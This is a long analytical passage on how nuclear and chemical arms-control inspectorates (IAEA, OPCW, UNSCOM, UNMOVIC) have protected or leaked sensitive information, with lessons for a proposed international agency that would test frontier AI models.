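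People are harder to isolate from the outside world. The IAEA's staff regulations bind officials to a duty of discretion indefinitely after they leave, whereas the OPCW's secrecy agreement lasts five years. But like the OPCW, the IAEA has difficulty punishing former staff. It also generally limits professional appointments to about seven years, so the number of former staff who remember confidential information keeps growing. An AI agency would probably lose people faster, to companies that could pay many times their salaries and would benefit from what they had seen.

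Governments can reject the inspectors who would learn their secrets. Under the standard agreement, the IAEA must get a state's consent before assigning it an inspector, and the state can also object later. Under the Additional Protocol, a state accepts an inspector by default if it does not object within three months, but it can still ask for the inspector's removal at any time. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board.

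A state's right to reject inspectors protects it from suspected spies, but the state can also use it to remove the most capable inspectors. In September 2023 Iran, which has long complained that the IAEA leaks its secrets, withdrew its acceptance of several of the most experienced inspectors working there. The IAEA protested but could not send them back. An inspectorate with a few hundred trained people can find substitutes, even if they are less skilled. Far fewer people can get a hidden cyber capability out of a frontier model, so a host state that rejected five of them might end the examination without formally refusing it. An AI agency could let states reject inspectors only before an inspection is due, or require states to accept someone from an agreed pool.

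### Access to a centrifuge hall

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that fuels reactors and bombs. Most reactors need 3–5% and a bomb needs about 90%. A centrifuge raises the proportion slightly by spinning uranium gas at high speed in a tube called a rotor, so a plant pipes thousands of centrifuges together in an arrangement called a cascade. The same machines can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs if the operators change the pipework or pass enriched gas through again.

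Inspectors at a centrifuge enrichment plant want to know whether anyone has reconnected the pipes or enriched uranium beyond the declared level. The owner wants to keep the rotors' material, dimensions, bearings and speed secret. The rotors spin inside closed casings and the pipes run outside them, so an inspector can walk the length of a cascade and see nearly everything relevant to the pipework while learning little about how the machines work.

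Plant operators were still reluctant to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls. Inspectors could have stayed outside and weighed the uranium entering and leaving, but a dishonest operator could then have brought in undeclared uranium and taken the product out by a different door. Between 1980 and 1983, six countries with centrifuge plants or plans for them (Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany) worked out a compromise with the IAEA and Euratom in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. Under it, inspectors may arrive unannounced a limited number of times a year, and the operator must admit them to the hall within two hours.

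The two hours before inspectors enter give staff enough time to cover a sensitive instrument or clear away papers, but rebuilding a cascade takes far longer. The inspectors follow an agreed route with an escort. They look for pipes, valves or connections that do not match the plant's design, may use portable detectors to check the enrichment of gas in the pipes, and wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to pick up dust. IAEA rules bar inspectors from operating a plant or telling its staff to carry out a particular operation.

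The dust that inspectors collect on cloths can reveal more than the owner intended to share. Even tiny particles of uranium show how highly it was enriched. In 2003, samples from Iran contained highly enriched particles that did not fit its declarations. Iran blamed imported parts, and the IAEA later matched much of the contamination to equipment from Pakistan, so the samples had also exposed a supplier. As with chemical samples, somebody must decide who may analyse them. The IAEA has its own laboratory in Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and can use 26 approved laboratories, including some in China, Russia and the United States. It sends them samples under codes that conceal the origin. Portable equipment now lets inspectors measure the enrichment of some uranium samples at the plant, which avoids shipping them and should reassure the owner.

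Article 7 of the Additional Protocol turned practices like these into a general right of managed access. A state can ask for limits on an inspection to protect commercial secrets, meet safety requirements or prevent the spread of "proliferation sensitive information". The limits must not stop the IAEA from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that the location contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity. A state can say in advance where it expects to ask for limits. Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice of a visit, or two hours if they are already inspecting elsewhere on the site.

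Article 7 covers both trade secrets and information hazards, but only the state can invoke it. A government that wants to hide a centrifuge from a competitor will use it. If the government is careless about a design that could help other states build weapons, the article gives the IAEA no equivalent right to hide that design from its own inspectors. An AI agency would need such a right, because a developer's government might not worry much about a finding that endangers people in another country.

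In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels and refused to let inspectors see them, saying that it was protecting its own technology. Some outside experts suspected that it was concealing foreign help. Brazil had not accepted the Additional Protocol (it still has not), so it and the IAEA had to negotiate under its existing agreement. By the end of the year they had agreed that inspectors could see the pipes and valves around the machines while most of each machine stayed hidden. This let the IAEA check the plant's declared use but did not settle where the technology came from.

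An AI agency could copy the centrifuge bargain when inspectors can answer their question without seeing inside the model. To check that a company had not secretly trained a very large model, for example, they might look at electricity use, the number of chips and when the chips ran, without reading any code. The bargain fails for dangerous capabilities, because hiding the model's interior to protect its architecture would also hide the evidence that grey-box and white-box access are meant to provide.

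### What outsiders cannot check

Each year the IAEA sends its Board a Safeguards Implementation Report, and the Board releases a short statement of conclusions with some background and a summary. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reported that inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field that year, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. The public did not learn how well each inspection went or which plants caused difficulties.

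The report to the Board has become less informative about results. *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), a briefing from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, compared the editions for 2000, 2010 and 2015. In 2000 the IAEA gave the percentage of plants at which inspectors had met two goals. The quantity goal was to check enough to conclude that nobody had diverted a bomb's worth of material during the period, and the timeliness goal was to check often enough to catch a sudden diversion. Inspectors fully met the quantity goal at 88% of the 276 facilities holding material that a state could use in a weapon without further enrichment, and partly met it at another 7%. The IAEA explained each failure without naming the plant or the country.

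By 2010 the IAEA had dropped the detailed explanations but still reported the number of plants where inspectors met their objectives. The 2015 edition gave no such results. For enrichment plants in the states with the fullest safeguards, for example, the 2010 edition reported 67 inspections, with objectives met at five of the six plants. The 2015 edition reported 81 inspections and 567 person-days of work at five plants.

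FDD accepted that the IAEA must protect confidential information, but complained that readers could no longer connect the inspectors' performance to the reassuring conclusion at the end or judge how much a reported problem mattered. A member state that pays for the system would have to take the conclusion on trust.

The IAEA can reasonably reply that it no longer judges each plant against one checklist. For a growing number of countries, its staff work out the routes by which the country could obtain material for a bomb, estimate how long each would take, and put more effort into the quicker ones. By June 2025 it had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states. A success rate by type of plant would fit this method badly and could mislead, because a missed goal often means that a camera failed or a visit was late. FDD's own briefing points out that a missed goal is not in itself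 evidence of diversion. Separate teams within the department review a selection of country assessments every year. The IAEA is also open about some gaps, and has said that it can no longer draw a conclusion for states that still have an outdated agreement exempting them from most checks, of which there were 13.

FDD had already answered part of this, noting that the IAEA's internal guidelines still set minimum goals for quantity and timeliness. The IAEA would therefore have had results to report, and the 2000 edition shows that it could report them without naming anyone. Internal reviewers can't replace outside ones either, because nobody outside can tell how rigorous they are. Even explanations of the method have had limited circulation. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) clarified the new approach for governments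 that had asked about it. The IAEA marked it for restricted distribution and official use only, though a website on arms control law has since posted it.

On balance, the critics are right about overall results, but the case for publishing them by type of plant is weaker than it looks. A table in the 2010 edition showed that inspectors had met their objectives at six of the eight enrichment plants they evaluated in states with a standard agreement and no Additional Protocol. The table didn't name the states, but very few fitted that description, Iran and Brazil among them, so an informed reader could make a good guess about where the other two plants were.

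Almost any number that an AI agency published could help identify a company, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. If the agency reported that one of five developers had failed the test for biological weapons, people would try to work out which one, and attackers would be among them. The agency could instead publish the number of attempts its evaluators made, the time they had and the kinds of access they received, averaged over several years. Outsiders could then judge how serious the testing was without learning which model was weakest. A separate panel of cleared experts from different countries could check the individual files, a check that the IAEA's public reporting does not offer.

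### Weapon designs in Iraq and Libya

Ordinary inspectors can do their work without knowing how to build a bomb, and the standard agreement keeps them away from military secrets. If a state takes nuclear material out of safeguards for a permitted military use, such as a submarine reactor, the IAEA is entitled to know the amount and composition of the material, but the arrangement must not involve classified knowledge of the activity.

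This separation broke down in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council told the IAEA to find and dismantle Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. That September, inspectors in Baghdad found weapon design documents. Someone had to read them to find out how far Iraq had got, and only a person who already understood weapons could do that properly.

The NPT made the choice of who could read a weapon design a legal question. Article I forbids the five states that the treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) to help any other state make them. Under Article II, the other members promise not to seek or receive such help. These articles bind states, and IAEA officials are supposed to be independent of their governments. But an inspector from Japan or Argentina who studied a workable design would take the knowledge home. The IAEA therefore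 relied on specialists from states that already had the weapons, who would learn little that was dangerous from a beginner's design.

The Security Council applied the same idea to its own members in December 2002, when Iraq handed over a declaration of about 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes. The five permanent members, which are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, received the complete text. The ten elected members waited for a version from which the inspectors had removed passages that could help someone make weapons. Some of them objected, with reason, because they were about to take part in decisions about war with less evidence than the permanent members had. But the complete text would have given ten more governments, including Syria's, information that could help someone build a bomb.

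Libya announced in December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, that it would give up its weapons programmes. It had obtained drawings and instructions for a nuclear warhead from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Press reports described an old Chinese design that arrived in a tailor's shopping bags. In February 2004 the IAEA told its Board that, according to Libya, it had nobody competent to evaluate the papers when it received them and would have had to ask the supplier for help.

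The IAEA and the American and British governments first disagreed over who was in charge. At a meeting in Vienna in January 2004, they agreed that the Americans and British would remove the sensitive items and the IAEA would verify the process. The IAEA sent its own weapon specialists to Tripoli, including Jacques Baute of France and Robert Kelley of the United States, who examined and sealed the warhead papers. Later that month an aircraft took the papers to the United States, where they remained under IAEA seal.

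The papers were evidence in an international investigation, but they went to the United States, following the same logic as the choice of inspectors. The United States already knew far more than the papers contained. Libya did not, and neither Libya nor Austria, where the IAEA has its headquarters, has nuclear weapons. The seal could not stop American officials from opening the package, but it would show the IAEA whether they had.

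An AI agency could use this kind of shared custody by leaving an encrypted file of attack transcripts in the developer's country, where most of the information already exists, and keeping the key itself. Neither side could then read the file alone, and the agency would not have to build an archive of cyberattacks at its headquarters that would attract thieves. The agency could also adapt the Libyan rule for choosing readers by asking what each reader would gain from the file. A vulnerability researcher at the company whose software is under attack already knows most of the relevant facts, as does the developer's own safety team.

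The nationality rule transfers badly to AI. The NPT supplied a short list of states whose experts could see weapon designs, and AI has no such list. Even experts from a country that builds frontier models could learn something new and harmful, such as a flaw that one of those models found in a power grid's controllers. If the agency still let only people from countries with frontier developers read such findings, most readers would be American or Chinese. Their governments have the strongest interest in using the findings against each other, and everyone else would have to trust them.

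The difficulty of using weapon designs also protected them. Libya could do little with its drawings because it lacked both designers and enough enriched uranium or plutonium. A working cyberattack needs no rare material, and a capable model may make up for a lack of skilled people, since a person who has the model that produced the attack can ask it to explain the difficult steps. Biological findings are somewhere in between, because a thief would still need a laboratory and some practical ability.

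Sealing worked best for paper, and even in the nuclear case it missed some copies. The Khan network's suppliers kept their own files. Swiss investigators found electronic weapon designs on network members' computers, and the IAEA reported in 2008 that the network held much of its sensitive information in electronic form, which made it easier to use and spread. The Swiss government had the files destroyed under IAEA supervision, then disclosed in 2009 that copies had survived in the prosecutors' archive. The United States made a similar mistake with captured Iraqi documents, which it had put online for the public to search. It took the site down in 2006 after reports that some of the documents described how to build a nuclear weapon.

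Test results start out as computer files. By the time an agency could seal one, copies might exist in the evaluator's logs, the company's monitoring system and a backup, so the agency would have to control copying from the start of a test. A warhead design is still dangerous after sixty years, but a finding about a software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once users have installed the fix. Unlike the IAEA with weapon designs, an AI agency could therefore set dates for publishing many of its cyber secrets, as long as it did not treat findings about pathogens the same way.

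## Leaks and spying at inspection bodies: UNSCOM, the OPCW and the IAEA

While the IAEA dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme after the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched for the country's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and paid their salaries. Because Iraq was hiding weapons, UNSCOM also asked governments for intelligence. The US Air Force lent it a U-2 spy plane and crew, according to TIME, and 40 or more other countries contributed. By 1998 UNSCOM officials could not tell how much the United States was learning through the inspections.

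### Eavesdropping through UNSCOM

In 1995 Scott Ritter, an UNSCOM inspector and former US Marine officer, suggested that inspectors carry commercial radio scanners to overhear the Iraqi units that were moving weapons out of their way. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM, approved the idea in 1996. The inspectors could not decode the recordings, so they took them to Britain, Israel and the United States. Thomas Lippman and Barton Gellman described the arrangement in a January 1999 Washington Post article, which Klevnas reposted in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. The transcripts came too late to catch anyone hiding weapons, but UNSCOM learned from them how Iraq did it.

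The units that hid weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and they used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs. Anyone monitoring those frequencies to find weapons would also learn about the security of a president whom the United States wanted to overthrow. Ekeus warned members of the Security Council about this overlap in early 1997.

By then he had lost control of some of the results. In September 1996 he complained to the head of the CIA that UNSCOM had received no data from three of its own collection missions (Gellman, 1999). In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and replaced the portable scanners with automatic equipment that sent signals to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service. It allowed only Richard Butler, Ekeus's Australian successor, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, to see the material. The Americans supplied partial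 transcripts, whereas Israel had supplied complete ones. UNSCOM officials grew so suspicious that the United States let them visit NSA headquarters to look at the raw material.

UNSCOM lost control because it collected information that only member states could read. An AI agency would be in the same position if it lacked the computing power to analyse its test logs and asked a member state to analyse them.

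A later article by Gellman (1999), published in March, described a separate operation that UNSCOM's chairmen had not approved. From March 1996, UNSCOM's cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites sent pictures to Baghdad through a chain of radio relay stations. According to unnamed US officials and documents, the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives who hid antennas inside them that could intercept the Iraqi army's microwave communications. The traffic was mostly ordinary military business, and one inspector remarked that UNSCOM had no interest in an army corps's troop rotations.

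The officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control, but thought discovery was unlikely and the intelligence was worth the risk. They also wanted a source that did not depend on a multinational body. The CIA reportedly told Duelfer about the operation so that UNSCOM's headquarters would not interfere, but did not tell Ekeus or Butler.

An Iranian agent in Baghdad seems to have noticed the eavesdropping before UNSCOM's leaders did. He told Tehran about encrypted transmissions and guessed that Americans were listening from the UN building. Britain intercepted his message and asked the National Security Agency about it in May 1997, but got no explanation.

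### Denials and admissions

The Washington Post published an outline of the scanner operation in October 1998 but withheld the details at the US government's request. On 6 January 1999, the Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence on Saddam Hussein's security. The Post's sources, advisers to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, said he had convincing evidence of this. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM* (1999), Annan's spokesman replied that Annan had only rumours. Some of the advisers admitted that Annan was trying to pressure Butler to resign, which gave the advisers a motive to make the claim.

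American officials first called the intelligence a by-product of the inspections, according to *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999). They then confirmed the scanner operation and admitted keeping some of the results, which they said had been of little value against the Iraqi government. A White House aide told TIME, "The whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq." That was true in the sense that UNSCOM existed to find things Iraq was hiding, but the Security Council had authorised it to look only for banned weapons.

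The story of the hidden antennas remains less certain. Ekeus doubted it because the relay stations stood in the open and Iraqi technicians, who constantly dismantled them, should have noticed anything odd. The US government had said in January that it had put no agents of its own on UN teams. In March its spokesmen declined to repeat a categorical denial, though this was not an admission.

When Ritter resigned in August 1998, he made almost the opposite accusation, that the United States had undermined UNSCOM by cutting off crucial intelligence. American officials replied that they had cut off only him, partly because the Justice Department was investigating whether he had improperly given secrets to Israel. Both accusations could be true, since the United States could have used the inspections for its own purposes while giving the inspectors too little intelligence.

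### The rules for UNSCOM's successor

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and never returned. Iraq had obstructed them for years, so the spying was not the only reason. But Iraq had long claimed that the inspectors were spying for hostile governments, and American officials had now confirmed part of this.

A panel chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim advised the Security Council on how to resume inspections. In *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, Amorim (1999) reported the panel's view that governments should supply intelligence without receiving any in return, and that nobody should use the monitoring system for other purposes. The panel also wanted more inspectors on UN contracts. Duelfer was one of its 20 members, and Gellman's report that the CIA had confided in Duelfer appeared between the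 panel's two sessions.

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war attributed the decision to allegations of bias and spying, in the chapter *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*. The new body's organisational plan, which the United Nations (2000) published, contained several safeguards against a repetition:

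- The UN would employ and pay most of the staff, who could not take instructions from any government. Experts on a government's payroll needed the chairman's express approval.
- Apart from the chairman, a single office would receive intelligence from governments, and its head would share sensitive items only with people the chairman chose.
- Intelligence would flow only towards UNMOVIC, though its staff could ask the providers questions.
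- UNMOVIC's own technical division would install and maintain all its equipment.

The technical division's role addressed the hidden antennas most directly, although it would have worked only if the division's technicians were loyal and knew what to look for. People on UN contracts can still secretly work for a government, but they no longer have the ordinary reasons for loyalty to one, such as salary and promotion at home.

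The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, objected to the one-way rule. Inspectors had often asked supplier countries about suspicious machines, and governments had used inspectors' findings to prosecute companies that broke export laws. The institute thought that refusing such exchanges would weaken inspections, and it distinguished them from spying missions outside the inspectors' mandate.

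The objection is even stronger for AI, because governments would need some of an agency's findings to defend against cyberattacks. A better rule would allow information out only for a stated purpose, such as fixing a flaw, and require a record of who received it. An agency could adopt UNMOVIC's approach to equipment with few changes. Its own engineers would inspect and build any testing software that a member state supplied, then run it on computers with no outside connection.

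### The Russian operation at the OPCW

On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence stopped four Russians who had parked a hired car at a hotel beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. The car contained an antenna and equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks from nearby, for example by imitating a network so that staff would connect to it and give away their login details. The men had arrived on diplomatic passports three days earlier. The Dutch government expelled them and kept the equipment.

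The Dutch defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, made the case public on 4 October. She identified the men as officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and released photographs of the car and its contents. The United States charged all four with hacking offences the same day. According to the Dutch, the men had also planned to travel to Spiez in Switzerland, where a laboratory analyses samples for the OPCW.

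The Dutch photographs and seized equipment are good evidence of an attempted hack. Russia called the trip routine and dismissed the accusations as spy mania, but never convincingly explained the equipment. The precise target can only be inferred. At the time, the OPCW was examining the nerve agent that had poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, and was preparing to investigate an attack in Douma, Syria, that Russia's ally, the Syrian government, was accused of carrying out. The Dutch said they intervened before the men got into the network.

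The OPCW's classification rules and secrecy agreements could not stop people who had never signed one. A network separate from the staff Wi-Fi would have limited the damage from a break-in, but Dutch counterintelligence officers prevented the break-in itself. An AI agency would also need a host country with a capable security service and the will to confront powerful states. Relying on that service carries a risk, because it too belongs to a member state, and the UNSCOM case shows that a member state can use such access to spy.

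The planned trip to Spiez matters because an intruder who can't get into headquarters may try a contractor. Outside laboratories, hotels and evaluators' home computers would be targets for anyone who wanted an AI agency's results. The agency's most sensitive work would be safer in a few places it controlled, even if this made testing slower.

### The Douma documents

On 7 April 2018 more than 40 people died in Douma, a town near Damascus that Syrian government forces were besieging. OPCW investigators examined two gas cylinders, one on a roof and one on a bed. In March 2019 they reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Their mandate did not include naming a culprit, but cylinders that fell from the air would point to the government, because the rebels had no aircraft.

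In May 2019 a website run by British academics published an internal engineering assessment by an OPCW employee, who thought it more likely that the cylinders had been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. That would suggest the scene was staged. WikiLeaks later published internal e-mails, including one in which another inspector complained that a draft of the interim report misrepresented the evidence. He argued that samples contained only minute traces of chlorine compounds and that the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine poisoning.

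Ian Henderson, who wrote the engineering assessment, put his case to an informal meeting of Security Council members in January 2020. According to a summary circulated by the United Nations (2020), he said that by July 2018 the team had serious doubts about whether a chemical attack had taken place. He also said that he was not a whistleblower, that he still held the OPCW in the highest regard, and that science and engineering should settle the dispute.

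The Director-General, Fernando Arias, stood by the official findings. In July 2019 he had ordered an inquiry into the leak, led by his deputy, Odette Melono, with two outside investigators. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) presents the inquiry's results and refers to the two dissenters only as Inspector A, who wrote the engineering assessment, and Inspector B.

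According to the investigators, Inspector A had only a minor supporting role in the Douma mission. Although his team leader had told him not to contact outsiders, he engaged university professors and let them believe that the OPCW had officially hired them. He corresponded with them from a personal e-mail account and gave them a USB drive that he said held only public material. A forensic analysis found Highly Protected documents and images on the drive. He also showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who did not need to know its contents.

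Inspector B had worked on the interim report. The investigators said he raised concerns about it and then agreed to it in writing. He left in August 2018 but kept discussing Highly Protected information with former colleagues, some of whom had no need to know it. In August 2019 he was still trying to recruit OPCW staff to challenge the final report.

The investigators had too little evidence to say that either man had given the assessment to the website. Inspector A refused to name everyone he had shared it with, and both refused to give evidence. The breaches the OPCW found are therefore separate from the leak that prompted the inquiry. Inspector A told officials that the publication had surprised him, but that he was happy his information was finally public.

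Arias argued that Inspectors A and B were not whistleblowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support them. The OPCW said most of the analysis took place in the last seven months of the investigation, after Inspector B had left and Inspector A had stopped helping the team. It included work by three independent experts in engineering, ballistics and metallurgy. Critics replied in *OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020) that the inquiry never addressed the substance of the leaked documents. That is correct, but the inquiry was about confidentiality and was poorly suited to settling a question of ballistics.

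Later findings favour the official account. In January 2023 a different OPCW team, tasked with identifying those responsible for chemical attacks, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people. The dissenters' supporters still reject this. The OPCW has struggled to persuade them partly because it withheld the names of its outside experts, so others cannot question those experts.

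The leak also helped the Syrian government, which was under investigation. In April 2020 its mission to the OPCW sent formal questions about the inquiry in a *Note Verbal* (2020) and asked the OPCW to publish them.

The need-to-know rule may have made the dispute worse. Inspector A had formed a firm view from some of the evidence, but he had no access to the witness interviews, laboratory results or outside experts' assessments that supposedly showed he was wrong. The OPCW then discounted his view because he had not seen everything. Both sides may have been sincere, but hardly anyone outside the organisation could check their claims.

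The OPCW responded with more confidentiality training, annual declarations by staff that they understood their duties, and a review of its rules against those of six other international organisations. These measures do not give dissenting inspectors a better way to object. An AI agency could expect similar disputes, for example if an evaluator believed that managers had played down a model's ability to help make a pathogen. The agency could let staff attach a dissent to the classified file and have cleared scientists from outside the team review it with access to all the evidence. It would also have to tell member states that a dissent existed, because otherwise the process would only make it easier to hide the dispute from them.

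### Iran's complaints about the IAEA

Iran has accused the IAEA of failing to protect its secrets since at least 2005. In February 2021 its ambassador in Vienna, Kazem Gharib Abadi, set out the complaint in a letter that Iran asked the IAEA to publish. The IAEA published the letter, without a reply, as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021) (INFCIRC/954).

Iran objected first to the detail in the Director General's reports. The reports gave quantities of nuclear material in grams and described how facilities were being built and run, though Iran's arrangements with the IAEA provided for publishing only summaries. Iran also complained that the reports reached the press before the Board met. The IAEA distributed them through a website called GovAtom, which Iran said had more than 1,000 users from all member states, including people who had left their diplomatic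 posts but still had working accounts.

Restricted IAEA reports have reached the press early. On 31 May 2025, for instance, news agencies cited one saying that Iran had 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the level needed for a bomb. One official with an account could have passed this number to a journalist, so no hacking was needed. With so many users, a leak would be likely even if each were very trustworthy, so Iran wanted the IAEA to send the reports only to the 35 members of the Board.

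Iran has a fairly strong textual case, because its safeguards agreement contains the standard rule that the Board needs the consent of the states concerned to publish even a summary. Iran's other requests included a Confidentiality Commission like the OPCW's and an investigation of Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards whom it accused of revealing secrets.

The IAEA can answer that the Board needs detail to do its job. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted precise limits on its uranium stockpile, and the Security Council asked the IAEA to report on compliance. A report without quantities could not have shown whether Iran was within the limits. If Iran could block publication, citizens of other countries would have to rely on their governments' descriptions of the report. The argument is weaker for construction details, and it does not justify giving accounts to retired diplomats.

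The IAEA has sometimes resisted powerful members' demands for disclosure. In August 2015 its head, Yukiya Amano, refused to show the US Congress a confidential arrangement for inspecting Parchin, an Iranian military site, saying he had a legal duty to protect it. Two weeks later the Associated Press published what it said was a draft. Amano complained that people were misrepresenting the arrangement, but confidentiality limited what he could say to correct them.

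Iran made a far more serious accusation in June 2025, when its state media said documents seized from Israel showed that the IAEA had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists, some of whom were later assassinated. On 13 June, the day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and killed more scientists. Iran's parliament then voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, rejected claims that he had taken Israel's side and said the attack was a political decision unrelated to the IAEA's reports.

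The accusation about the names remains unproven, and Israel had other ways to learn them. In 2007 the Security Council published a sanctions list that named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, killed in 2020, and Fereydoon Abbasi, killed in 2025. In 2018 Israeli agents stole a large archive of Iranian nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran.

The IAEA used Israeli intelligence in deciding where to inspect. A government that supplies a tip can learn from the inspectors' response even if they tell it nothing directly. A request to visit a building shows that they took the tip seriously, and a later report may reveal what they found. An AI agency that acted on a government's tip about a rival's secret model would have the same problem. It could make the connection between the tip and the visit harder to see by delaying some visits and mixing them with routine ones.

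### Which rules could have helped

A ban like UNMOVIC's on sending intelligence to governments would have ruled out the scanner operation, because UNSCOM's chairman had knowingly approved it. UNSCOM would then have had to employ its own codebreakers or do without. A rule would not have stopped the hidden antennas, since the people who installed them were already deceiving their hosts. To find the antennas, UNSCOM needed its own technicians who could take a relay station apart.

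Rules were even less useful against the GRU. They could limit what an intruder found, by requiring that sensitive files stay off connected networks or at the inspected site, but keeping intruders out depended on technical defences and the Dutch security service.

The OPCW's rules already forbade what Inspectors A and B did, and both had signed secrecy agreements. The threat of discipline did not deter them, perhaps because they believed they were correcting a serious error. Blocking the copying of Highly Protected files to ordinary USB drives would have done more to protect the material, though it could not have stopped either man from repeating what he remembered.

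Written rules had the best chance of preventing the leaks of IAEA reports. The IAEA could close old accounts, send the full version to fewer people and give each reader a slightly different copy, so that a leaked passage would reveal who leaked it. These measures cost little compared with guarding a building against a foreign army's hackers. However, the governments that would have to approve the rules are also the most likely sources of the leaks, and many benefit when an embarrassing report about a rival reaches the press. An AI agency would do better to settle the distribution list before its first report, when no government knows whose models will look bad.

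## The enclave trial: testing a model while both sides keep their secrets

The leaks at UNSCOM, the OPCW and the IAEA all involved information that inspectors already held. Arms-control scientists have tried to build equipment that would let inspectors check a secret object without learning the secret. The United States and Russia had a use for such equipment in the 1990s, when both were dismantling nuclear warheads and had tonnes of plutonium left over. They considered letting the IAEA confirm that this plutonium stayed out of new weapons, but its mass, shape and composition could reveal how the warheads worked.

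### Plutonium behind an information barrier

The United States, Russia and the IAEA started the Trilateral Initiative in 1996. According to Shea (2001), *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, its experts considered every possible way of measuring the plutonium and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets to anyone who saw the raw data. Converting the plutonium to an unclassified form first would have solved the problem, but could have taken decades.

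The experts chose an information barrier, equipment that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only an agreed answer. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, described the design. It answered three questions about a sealed container. Does it hold plutonium? Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, as in weapons material? Does the plutonium weigh more than an agreed threshold? A measurement would work like this:

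1. The machine calibrates its gamma-ray detector, measures the background radiation and checks its neutron counter against a sample of californium-252. The operator can only press a few simple switches.
2. Staff put the container in a shielded chamber. The detectors record gamma rays, which show the mix of isotopes, and neutrons, which help show how much plutonium there is.
3. A computer inside the barrier calculates the results and compares them with the agreed values.
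4. The inspectors see only yes or no. The raw data stay in memory that empties when the power goes off, and a watchdog circuit cuts the power if anyone breaks into the system.

The inspected country would build the machine and certify that it did not leak secrets. A dishonest government could therefore have rigged it to pass every sample. To guard against this, the designers gave the machine an open mode, in which inspectors could see the raw data from unclassified samples. The measuring equipment received no signal indicating which mode was on, so a cheat could not easily program it to work correctly only during tests. The inspectors were also to receive plutonium samples that should fail as well as ones that should pass. Even so, Shea called authentication, or confirming that the machine is genuine, the IAEA's most challenging task.

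Secrecy also made the equipment harder to repair. Langner and colleagues reported that builders of two American prototypes spent a long time trying to diagnose faults that appeared only in secure mode, where they had no diagnostic information.

No inspector has ever used the system under a treaty. By late 2001 the model agreement was in its ninth draft, but neither country had made a legal commitment. The project ended in 2002 as political priorities changed in both countries. Scientists continued the technical work and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. The Initiative showed that three parties who distrusted one another could agree on a design, but nobody has tested it against a government trying to cheat.

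### A warhead check that never records the secret

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in *Nature* that protected the secret without a computer. They adapted an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose inspectors have one warhead they trust, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile, and want to know whether a second object is identical. They could send a beam of neutrons through each object onto a grid of detectors filled with a gel in which passing neutrons leave bubbles. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the pattern of bubbles would show the warhead's interior.

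The host hides the picture by secretly putting some bubbles in each detector beforehand. If the beam alone would leave 1,000 bubbles in a detector, the host preloads 700 where a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through, and 200 where it lets 800 through. After a test of a genuine warhead, every detector holds about 1,000 bubbles, and the inspectors see a uniform grid. A dummy that let 450 neutrons through at the first position would leave about 1,150 bubbles there.

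Random variation does not reveal the secret either. The numbers of preloaded and new bubbles both follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for random counts. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, and its spread depends only on the total average. A detector that averages 700 preloaded and 300 new bubbles therefore gives the same distribution of totals as one that averages 200 and 800.

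A dishonest host could preload detectors to suit a dummy, so the host has to prepare two sets, and the inspectors choose at random which one goes behind the trusted warhead. If one set suits the dummy, there is a 50% chance that it goes behind the trusted warhead and the grid shows a mismatch. The host's chance of escaping detection is therefore at most 1 in 2 for one test and at most 1 in 1,024 for ten independent tests.

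The method protects the host only if the host is honest and careful. If someone loads the wrong number of bubbles or puts a warhead in at a slight angle, the mismatch reveals something about the design. In 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston tried the method on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. No government has used it on warheads under a treaty.

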